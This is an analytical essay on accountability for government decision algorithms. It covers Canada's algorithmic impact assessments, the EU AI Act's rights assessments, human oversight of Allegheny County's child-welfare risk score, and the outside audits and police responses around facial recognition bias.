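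The available figures for published assessments are partial. According to *CIMM* (2023), IRCC's reply to a question from a member of Parliament, the department had published seven by September 2023, more than any other federal department or agency. It has since published more, including one for study permit extensions in November 2025.

Dividing even a full count of assessments by the register's 409 systems would not show what share of the systems that need an assessment have one. The register includes early research, which needs no assessment, and many tools that have nothing to do with decisions about individuals. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, but that does not show how many need an assessment, because software that helps officers sort visa files is also internal. The directive also covers rule-based software that a register of AI might omit. The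 government assembled the register partly from published assessments, so it is a poor tool for finding systems that lack a required one. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, noted that assessments are meant to be on the open data portal "and some are", and suggested that the register link to them.

Some important systems are exempt. The directive covers about 97 institutions but not the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. It also excludes national security systems and any system that departments developed or bought before April 2020 and have not significantly changed. The last exemption applies to IRCC's system for electronic travel authorizations, which people from many countries need to fly to Canada. The system gives final approval to some applications without an officer, so it has more autonomy than the visitor visa system, yet IRCC lists its assessment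 as "not required".

Departments also have some discretion over which tools need an assessment. IRCC says that several tools that assign applications to officers, including one for study permits, need no assessment because they do not make or recommend a decision. The government's guide on scope is broader, and includes systems that support a decision at any point in the process and rules that people wrote using their own judgement. A tool that sends complicated files to one group of officers and simple ones to another arguably supports the decision, though IRCC could reply that the tool only distributes work. At present, the department makes the initial decision about whether such a tool needs an assessment.

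There appears to be no published account of a department changing or abandoning a project because of its assessment. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because departments have to publish only the final version, before launch. A project that an official cancelled after seeing the first score would leave no public trace. When a project goes ahead, readers see the final answers but not what the team changed between the two assessments. If the government published both, outsiders could begin to tell whether the exercise affects design.

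### The objection that departments grade themselves

The people who answer the questionnaire usually want the project to go ahead, and a higher impact level brings them more work. At Level IV, they would have to ask a cabinet committee for permission. Many of the answers depend on their own judgement, such as how severe or reversible an effect would be, and they have to supply supporting documents only on request.

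It can also be hard to tell who gave the answers. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), for a system that handles work permit applications, lists the respondent as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title as "N/A". This is an example of the problem of many hands, in a document meant to assign responsibility. The current questionnaire improves on this by including the name of the assistant deputy minister responsible.

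Peer review is the main check on a department's own account, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells departments to contact and select the reviewers themselves. Reviewers can be academics, contractors or people from elsewhere in government. Shared Services Canada, another federal body, reviewed IRCC's system for visitor record applications. Such reviewers may know the technology well and have no stake in immigration targets, but they are still part of the same government. The 2023 directive called for a review of the system. The 2024 draft extended the review to the assessment itself, which matters more for catching scores that understate a system's impact. The larger weakness is that Level I systems need no review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids the check that might have exposed the error.

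In its reply to the member of Parliament, IRCC reported that all seven of its assessments up to September 2023 came out at Level II. Those ratings may well be correct, since most of the systems did similar work, but outsiders cannot tell unless someone independent scores the systems again. IRCC also said that nobody had found it or any of its employees in breach of the directive, and that it had received a perfect score for compliance in a government management review. This is evidence that IRCC followed the procedure, but not much evidence that its answers were accurate or that the visa system was fair.

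Defenders of self-assessment can argue that it happens early, whereas an outside auditor often arrives once a system is running and changes are expensive. The questionnaire requires officials to explain at the outset why they want to automate a decision, whom it could harm and whether the harm would be reversible. They must also consult the department's lawyers from the concept stage. An outside auditor would have to get much of this information from the system's designers, who know the most about it. Once the assessment is published, journalists and members of Parliament can challenge specific statements in it.

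This is a good argument for having the form, though it does not justify using the same answers to decide how much scrutiny a system gets. The questions can also come late, as they did for the visa system. IRCC had been running its pilot for more than three years when it published the assessment. Three days later, it announced that it was extending the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. The directive did not exist when the pilot began, so IRCC broke no rule by starting without an assessment, but the assessment can hardly have shaped the original design.

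The consequences of a poor assessment are also uncertain. The 2023 directive allows the Treasury Board to respond to non-compliance with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act. The 2024 draft dropped this clause, although the powers in the Act presumably remain. Before launching a system, departments would also have to send the Secretariat a summary of how it meets the directive under the draft, which would give the Secretariat a chance to question them while they could still make changes.

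### The European Union's version

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a similar exercise, called a fundamental rights impact assessment. It applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk AI, and to companies that use AI to score people's credit or set prices for life and health insurance. Before first using the system, these organizations must describe how they will use it, who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, and what they will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must send the results to a regulator, whereas Canadian departments must publish theirs.

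Deployers in the EU also assess themselves, but their answers do not produce a score that can reduce their duties. The AI Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, although a developer can sometimes argue that a listed system poses no significant risk. A one-point difference in a score therefore cannot determine whether a human makes the decision, but very different systems within a category are treated alike.

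The EU assessment was due to become mandatory in August 2026. After industry pressure, described in Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), Parliament approved a delay to the high-risk rules on 16 June. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The assessment should now become mandatory on 2 December 2027. *Regulatory Watch Wednesday* (2026) reported that both institutions had backed that date in March for uses such as employment and law enforcement.

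## Human oversight of a child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County

Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision once a system reaches Level III. This requirement protects people only if the person deciding notices the software's mistakes and acts on them. Some of the best evidence on whether decision-makers do so comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff at the county's child-welfare hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families from 1 to 20, to help decide which to investigate.

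### How the score works

State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect, so the score has no effect on those. For other reports, such as those of milder neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, staff can "screen in" the family for an investigation or "screen out" the report.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how the county handles a call. A caseworker takes the call, looks up the family in county records, and judges both the immediate danger to the children and the longer-term risk. The caseworker recommends a decision and only then runs the tool. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision.

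The tool draws on a county data warehouse with records of earlier reports, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and addiction services, and public benefits, though the records used have changed between versions. The original version combined two statistical models. One estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Staff saw the higher of the two scores. A later version, in use in 2021, estimated only the chance of removal from home.

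The score is a rank, not a probability. A 20 means that a child's estimated risk is in the top 5% of the county's past data. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, reports that fewer than half of the children with the top score are later removed from home. A worker who took a 20 to mean near certainty of removal would be badly mistaken.

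Staff also see a single result for the whole family, based on the child with the highest score. In the ACLU's example, a family has three children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18, and the report concerns only the five-year-old. Under the rules in force at the time of the audit, the family is "high risk" because the eldest child's score reaches 18, and the county must investigate unless a supervisor overrides the rule. If every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the recommendation is to screen out the report. In all other cases staff get no recommendation.

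Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The department's earlier wording, which referred to future involvement in child welfare, was more accurate. Foster care placement depends partly on the county's own decisions, so a high score partly reflects how the agency treated similar families in the past.

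### What the county published and commissioned

The county was unusually open about the tool. It chose the developers, a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, through a competitive tender. It published the methods, an ethical analysis and its own response in a package called *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). It hired a consultancy to study how the tool was introduced, and it hired researchers at Stanford University to evaluate the tool's effects. It also gave other academics data and access to its offices.

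The county also held public meetings, six of them about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) criticizes this consultation. Presenters told people that the tool used only data the county already had, which does not settle whether the county should use the data for this purpose. The outside stakeholders named in the consultancy's study included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but not parents the county had investigated.

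The county asked Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, for an ethical analysis of the proposed tool. In *Ethical Analysis* (2017), Dare and Gambrill considered whether the county could justify using it when a report came in. They recognised that people might be unable to keep their records out of the databases, but found the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because they judged it more accurate than the alternatives. They also thought such tools more transparent. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), Allegheny County DHS endorsed their claim that it would be ethically troubling not to use the most accurate way of predicting risk.

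This was an early attempt at a moral audit, since it addressed whether the county should use the tool at all. However, much of the argument rests on how accurately the tool predicts removals. If the county removed some children unnecessarily in the past, a more accurate tool would more reliably repeat those mistakes by flagging similar families.

NCCPR, a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals of children, disputes that the review was independent. The county commissioned it, and Dare's university also employed Irene de Haan, a member of the development team. These ties are a good reason to check the claim about accuracy against other evidence, though they do not make the reasoning wrong.

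Evaluations of the tool have had mixed results. According to Cheng and colleagues, Stanford's first evaluation, from 2019, found that decisions to investigate became more accurate, while decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less so. A second evaluation compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from the 17 months to March 2021. According to the county's summary of this work, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), staff investigated fewer low-scoring children and substantially more high-scoring ones. The overall chance of investigation rose by two percentage points. The tool's effect is hard to isolate because the later period included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and changes in county policy.

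### Whether workers caught wrong scores

People who use decision software can show automation bias, following the output even when other information contradicts it, or algorithm aversion, ignoring the output even when it would help. A technical fault accidentally gave hotline staff false scores, which allowed a test for automation bias that researchers could hardly have set up deliberately.

From August 2016 until December 2017, the tool sometimes read information about a family as zero when the records contained something else. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. The study's sample was 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding cases where staff had no choice. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

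Staff investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the tool's introduction, but afterwards their choices followed the score more closely. They still overrode 34% of all the tool's mandatory labels, and 43% of the mistaken ones, by declining to investigate, although each override needed a supervisor's approval.

Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, since after investigating, the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the rest.

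De-Arteaga and colleagues found that when scores were too high, screeners clearly corrected for the error only at the top of the scale. Most families wrongly marked for mandatory investigation were still investigated. Some of these investigations may have been warranted anyway, since a corrected score is still only a prediction. Even so, the evidence that oversight protected children whose scores were too low is stronger than the evidence that it protected families from unnecessary investigation.

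The workers also appear not to have noticed the fault itself. They could see when a score did not fit a family, but they each saw only one case at a time and could not see the values behind the score. To detect a pattern of wrong inputs, someone must compare many scores with the underlying records, and human review of individual cases is a poor substitute.

### What workers did to the racial gap

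Cheng and colleagues studied a different kind of correction by comparing the decisions staff made from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The county never proposed this policy, but the comparison isolates what the workers contributed.

After the paper was finished, the county told the researchers that some of the data had errors, including identification numbers shared by several children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the calculations with corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

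| Who decides | Gap in original paper | Black children investigated (corrected) | White children investigated (corrected) | Gap (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, cut-off of 15 | 20.0 points | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the score | 9.0 points | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 11.3 points | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The main result held after the correction, as workers still removed more than half of the gap that the score alone would have produced. The chosen cut-off of 15 gives one of the largest possible gaps, but in the original analysis the workers' gap was smaller than the score's at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

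To find out how this happened, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Most thought the tool scored families with long histories in public systems too high, and in Allegheny these are more often Black families. In one case the tool gave a family a score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation and wanted to screen out the report. Some workers consciously adjusted for racial bias in the reports and records, while others narrowed the gap unintentionally by looking at the whole case.

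As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because one group of children may need more protection. In the corrected figures, the gap fell only slightly, from 7.8 points before the tool was introduced to 7.1 afterwards. Much of the workers' achievement was in keeping the score from widening a gap that already existed.

The county takes a more favourable view. Its summary of the second Stanford evaluation reports that the tool and related policy changes closed 32% of the racial gap in investigations, but this result was not statistically significant. The summary also cites "other independent studies", including *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), which found a significant reduction of 46%. Two of its three authors helped to build the tool, so the study is not independent.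 Its method may still be sound, and it accounts for trends that a simple before-and-after comparison misses.

The correction had a larger effect on the comparison of accuracy. In the original data, the score alone would have been correct for 51.0% of children, and workers using it were correct for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the score was correct for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also noted that workers were not trying to predict removals. Accuracy is therefore not a clear ethical reason to give the score priority over the workers using it.

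### The outside audit and the county's reply

The ACLU's auditors examined who had made the choices built into the tool. The county gave them data on past reports, with about 800 variables, and the model's weight for each factor. They then retrained the model without some of the data. They argued that decisions developers treat as technical, such as which records to include, are policy decisions, and that the families affected had no real chance to debate them.

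For example, if each household received one label, the model would have marked 33% of households with a Black member as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households also received higher scores than other households with the same number of children. The developers had mostly reported the tool's performance for individual children, although staff see a result for the household.

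The auditors also examined factors that families can never change, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. Of the households with a Black member, 65% had the jail marker, compared with 40% of other households. The developers' main measure of performance was the probability that the model ranks a child who was later removed above one who was not, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Leaving out all such "ever-in" factors lowered it only from 0.739 to 0.737.

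The county could therefore have dropped these factors with almost no loss of predictive performance. For reports involving five or more children, this would have narrowed the racial gap in recommended investigations only modestly, from 17.4 to 15.6 points. Most of the disparity in these large households came from elsewhere in the model or the data.

A record of using county mental health or addiction services could add up to three points to a score. This matters most to parents with disabilities who rely on public services, because records of private treatment are unlikely to be in the database. *Not magic*, a 2023 Associated Press investigation by Ho and Burke, describes a couple with developmental disabilities whose baby the county placed in foster care after they took her to hospital with dehydration. The county would not tell them what score, if any, the tool had given them, so they could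 not challenge it.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and received none before publication. The county also did not answer Ho and Burke's detailed questions about the audit, but defended the use of disability data. It argued that the data can be predictive, that parents with disabilities may need extra support, and that social workers could already see the same records. The retraining results weaken the first argument, because the model predicted removals almost as well without the behavioural health data. In the last argument, the county overlooks the difference between letting a worker weigh a record in context and adding points for it automatically.

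There is little sign that the audit changed the tool. The county told the Associated Press that it had removed some variables over time, including welfare benefits and birth records. The ACLU attributes an earlier removal of benefits data to a change in the data's format, and reports that the version in use in 2023 again included mental health diagnoses. Ho and Burke reported that the US Justice Department was looking into possible discrimination against people with disabilities. WESA (2023) quoted the county as saying it had not heard from the department. The tool is still in use, according to the county's web page.

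Oregon abandoned a tool inspired by Allegheny's in June 2022, about two months after an Associated Press investigation raised concerns about racial bias in such tools and before the ACLU published its audit. Press coverage therefore seems to have had more influence there than a formal audit.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green is much less hopeful about human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. He argued that the policies also legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer objections by pointing to the person in charge, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposed instead that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify its use,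 show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval.

In the studies of the technical fault and the racial gap, hotline workers corrected some errors, which is evidence against the strongest version of Green's first claim. The studies fit the second claim better. The county describes its tool as designed "to support, not replace, professional judgment", but call workers cannot change which records the model uses or how it combines the children's scores. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that workers have to reduce the biases of a system meant to improve their decisions. If they do this well, the results look better and the county has less reason to fix the model.

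The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) analysed 4,681 reports. Teams of about five workers could consult a risk score for a random selection of these reports. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions and remained free to disagree with it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change and the teams did not simply investigate more high-scoring children. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

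Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers who had the score did better than the score would have done alone, but this is less certain because the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided. Racial and other disparities in harm to children roughly halved, but the change was not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black. The trial is part of a research programme led by two of the tool's developers, though Grimon and Mills registered their plans in advance and measured harm with hospital records that the child-welfare agency did not control.

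This trial shows that a score can improve decisions when people are free to disagree with it, but not that a legal requirement for human review would have the same effect elsewhere. Green therefore still seems right to demand evidence about the particular arrangement, and a trial like this one is a good way to provide it.

In the verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), the workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. These objections are sensible, but workers can also use them to defend a decision they have already made. A high rate of overrides is therefore weak evidence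 of good oversight unless someone checks whether the overrides were right.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs information that does not come from the algorithm. Allegheny workers could read the caller's account and look up the original records, so they sometimes had correct details that the tool lacked. They knew much less about the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites research in which call screeners were told little about how it worked and made a game of guessing how it behaved. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether more explanation would have helped. Seeing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to check the records.

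Checking takes time, and earlier research links time pressure to relying too much on software. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each family, but they divided the work, with one person looking up records while another took notes. An agency that introduced a score to cut staff would probably lose much of the benefit of human review.

The person overseeing a tool must also have the authority to reject its result. Allegheny's caseworkers could recommend overriding a mandatory investigation, but only a supervisor could approve the override, with a written reason. This makes agreeing with the tool easier than disagreeing. The written reasons could be useful to an auditor, though. The county could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons when staff follow a doubtful score.

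Finally, the overseer needs a reason to disagree with the score. Allegheny's workers formed a view before they saw it, and they were responsible for children's safety, which is a different goal from predicting foster care. Many had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, an advantage that will fade as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had made decisions without it. Agencies could have new staff practise on calls without a score, so that they learn to form their own judgment and can compare it with the score later.

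## Facial recognition: outside audits and what companies and police did next

The ACLU's audit of Allegheny County's tool appears to have changed little, but an earlier outside audit had much more visible results. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. All three products misclassified women with darker skin far more often than other people, and all three companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the results.

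Guessing someone's sex is a different task from facial recognition, in which software judges whether two photographs show the same person. Police mostly want facial recognition, so people later disagreed about how far the findings applied to police software.

### A test set of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru first needed better test photographs. In a set of photographs of 500 people that the US government had released in 2015, only about 22 of the people were women with darker skin, so a product could fail on most of them and still have high average accuracy.

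Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and their websites offered portraits that researchers could freely use. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. Women with darker skin made up 21.3% of the new set.

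In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through each company's online service, as any customer could. Unlike some later audits of hiring software, this did not require the companies' cooperation.

| Error rate, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
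| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

For darker-skinned women, IBM's and Face++'s products were not much better than tossing a coin, which would give an error rate of about 50%. The overall figures barely show this.

Lower photo quality in the African portraits cannot explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Skin colour may not explain the whole gap either, since the companies' training data may also have lacked certain face shapes or hairstyles.

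Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm at the time, so the audit had a tie to one of the companies it tested, and Microsoft's product did best. But the portraits came from public websites, and outsiders could repeat the test.

### What the companies did after the audit

On 19 December 2017 the three companies received the paper with their names removed. The New York Times reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018. Computer security researchers similarly warn a company privately about a flaw before they publish, so that the company has time to fix it. Naming several competitors at once added pressure, because a company that did nothing would compare badly with one that fixed its product.

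*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon, whose face software police were using, and Kairos, a small firm that had responded publicly to the first audit.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
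| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

After the three companies named in the first audit updated their products, their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's and Kairos's products made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were higher than the updated rates of all three companies.

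Amazon and Kairos are too weak a control group to show that naming the other three companies caused those three to improve. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. There were only five companies, and the researchers picked the two extra ones for particular reasons. The three named companies had also received private notice seven weeks before the publicity, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of naming them from the effect of telling them about the problem.

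IBM's timing raises another doubt, because it released its new version 66 days after the notice, fast enough to suggest it had already been working on one. The companies could also have tuned their products to this test. The researchers had not given them the portraits, but the paper contained enough detail for anyone to reassemble them, and IBM built its own version of the set.

Other evidence makes it likely that the audit got the three companies it tested to fix a known type of flaw sooner than they otherwise would have, though nobody can say how much sooner. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, and the largest improvements were for the group it had singled out (though there were already very few errors on lighter-skinned men). Kairos had clearly heard about the problem by August 2018, but its product still had it, so general awareness was evidently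 not enough to fix every product within six months.

### Amazon's objections and the withdrawals of 2020

Amazon rejected the findings in January 2019. It objected that guessing someone's sex is not facial recognition, that the researchers had tested an outdated version, and that police should accept only matches with a confidence score of at least 99%.

Amazon was right that classifying sex and matching faces are different tasks, and a company can fix the first without changing the second. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019 and found a similar problem in face matching. When the software compared two photographs, it wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. This does not establish the rate for Amazon's own product, but it makes the distinction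 between the tasks much less reassuring. The re-audit tested the version Amazon offered customers in August 2018, and a later update would not change what those customers had been using.

The choice of confidence threshold can greatly affect the measured error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, counting only answers above 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found 17.0%. Neither figure is necessarily wrong. Which one is relevant depends on the threshold customers use, and an outside auditor often cannot find that out.

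In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law on it. These decisions went much further than correcting an error rate, but they came more than two years after the first audit, during the mass protests for racial equality in the United States. By then, several cities had banned or restricted the technology, the ACLU had run its own test of Amazon's software, and some Amazon shareholders had asked the company to stop selling it to police.

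The audit's influence on the withdrawals was mostly indirect. It gave campaigners and members of Congress evidence that was hard to dismiss, which they cited in letters to companies and federal agencies. Crediting the audit with the withdrawals themselves would overstate its role, especially as Amazon had spent the previous year disputing the research.

### How British police gave up a stricter setting

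Companies that sell software can often fix a flaw without making the product worse in other ways. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii all reduced their overall error rates while narrowing the gap in error rates between groups. Organisations that use the software may lose more by fixing a flaw, as happened with the face-search system in the UK's Police National Database.

The database holds about 19 million photographs of people police have detained. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV, and the software lists people who look similar. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, says in its *Summary* (2025) of tests of the system that police forces make about 25,000 such searches a month. It buys the software from a company called Cognitec.

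A photograph appears on the list only if its similarity score reaches the system's threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more names, including more wrong ones. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to find out how the errors vary between groups. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, drawn from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among roughly 180,000 police photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The database included the volunteer's own photograph in some searches but not in others, where any match was therefore false.

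The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives these results:

| Threshold | Right person found, if present | False match, all | False match, white people | False match, Asian people | False match, Black people | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
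| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced a false match almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. At 0.85, the differences in false matches were not statistically significant, and the software still found the right person 97.4% of the time. At 0.90, it found 98% of the Asian volunteers but only 87% of the Black volunteers. Missed matches make some suspects harder to find but do not put innocent people under suspicion.

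A false match affects someone whose photograph is already in the database, usually someone from the same group as the suspect. The laboratory estimated which groups these people would come from if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of the arrests it used, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be 9% of the people the software wrongly listed first.

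These were good photographs, and CCTV images are often worse, so the rates in real investigations could be quite different. The laboratory also tested only the software, not the officers who check its suggestions.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, uses internal documents to reconstruct what police did with the findings. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias, according to its own documents. It reversed the decision a month later, after the share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14% and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

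At 25,000 searches a month, that means the number returning a potential match fell from 14,000 to 3,500. Some of the lost matches would certainly have been real suspects. But in these figures a search counts as productive even if every person on the list is innocent, so a system that makes more false matches appears more useful. To justify the reversal, the police would have to show how many of the lost matches were correct, which the published figures do not include. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias.

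### The official reply

The Home Office published the test results in December 2025 and said the software was more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using, but the Home Office said the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, that is true only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where at least one in ten searches for Black women produced a false match, so the circumstances do not seem very limited.

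Its main defence was human oversight. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must check each suggestion and look for other evidence, so the software never decides alone. The police also reissued their training and guidance. According to their documents, as of November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches.

These checks probably catch many mistakes, but the evidence from Allegheny County suggests that the Home Office should measure how many. False matches are hard for officers to notice because the software selects faces that resemble the suspect's. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes how Thames Valley Police arrested Choudhury after a facial recognition system flagged him. The force told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied racial profiling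 on the grounds that officers had assessed the images themselves. It was defending the arrest with a review that had failed to prevent it, which is close to what Ben Green feared from human oversight policies.

The bodies that might have held the police to account knew very little. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police, but it learned of the bias only about a week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), which called this "disappointing". The laboratory had far better access than Buolamwini and Gebru, including control over the threshold. But the Home Office had commissioned its work, and the results stayed for over a year with organisations that had reasons to keep the system as productive as possible.

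The police did not automatically get a fix from the software's maker either. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that the database ran version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec, the vendor, said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias, a claim the Home Office could have tested.

The Home Office instead bought a different algorithm and planned to test it in early 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine the use of the existing system. Earlier in 2025, the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

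In August 2026 the regulator was still pressing police to follow its recommendations on facial recognition (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). On 4 November the Home Office announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start using the new algorithm "from next year". The government also plans a law requiring independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

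The November announcement describes the new algorithm as "without bias". A year earlier the Home Office had claimed only that police could use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old algorithm also had settings at which the variation in false matches was not significant, and police chiefs abandoned a stricter setting because it gave them too few names. The new software may well find more of the right people at a strict threshold, which would make it easier for police to keep one. But the watchdog will have to check which threshold each force uses, as well as which algorithm it has bought.

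### Whether equal accuracy makes the technology acceptable

If the new algorithm worked equally well on everyone at the setting police use, it would pass a compliance audit for bias and give police a more effective way to identify people from any photograph. For someone who objects to police having that power, the improvement could make matters worse.

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues (2020) warned that well-meant audits in their own field can harm the people they are supposed to protect, particularly when organisations use the audited technology in ethically questionable ways. An audit that focuses on error rates encourages companies to reduce them. A company can then sell a more accurate surveillance tool, citing the audit as evidence of its quality, without anyone having considered whether the customer should have it.

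Improving facial recognition for people with darker skin can also harm them. To make the software more accurate, a company needs more photographs of them. After the first audit, IBM assembled a dataset called Diversity in Faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The people in them had never agreed to help train facial recognition.

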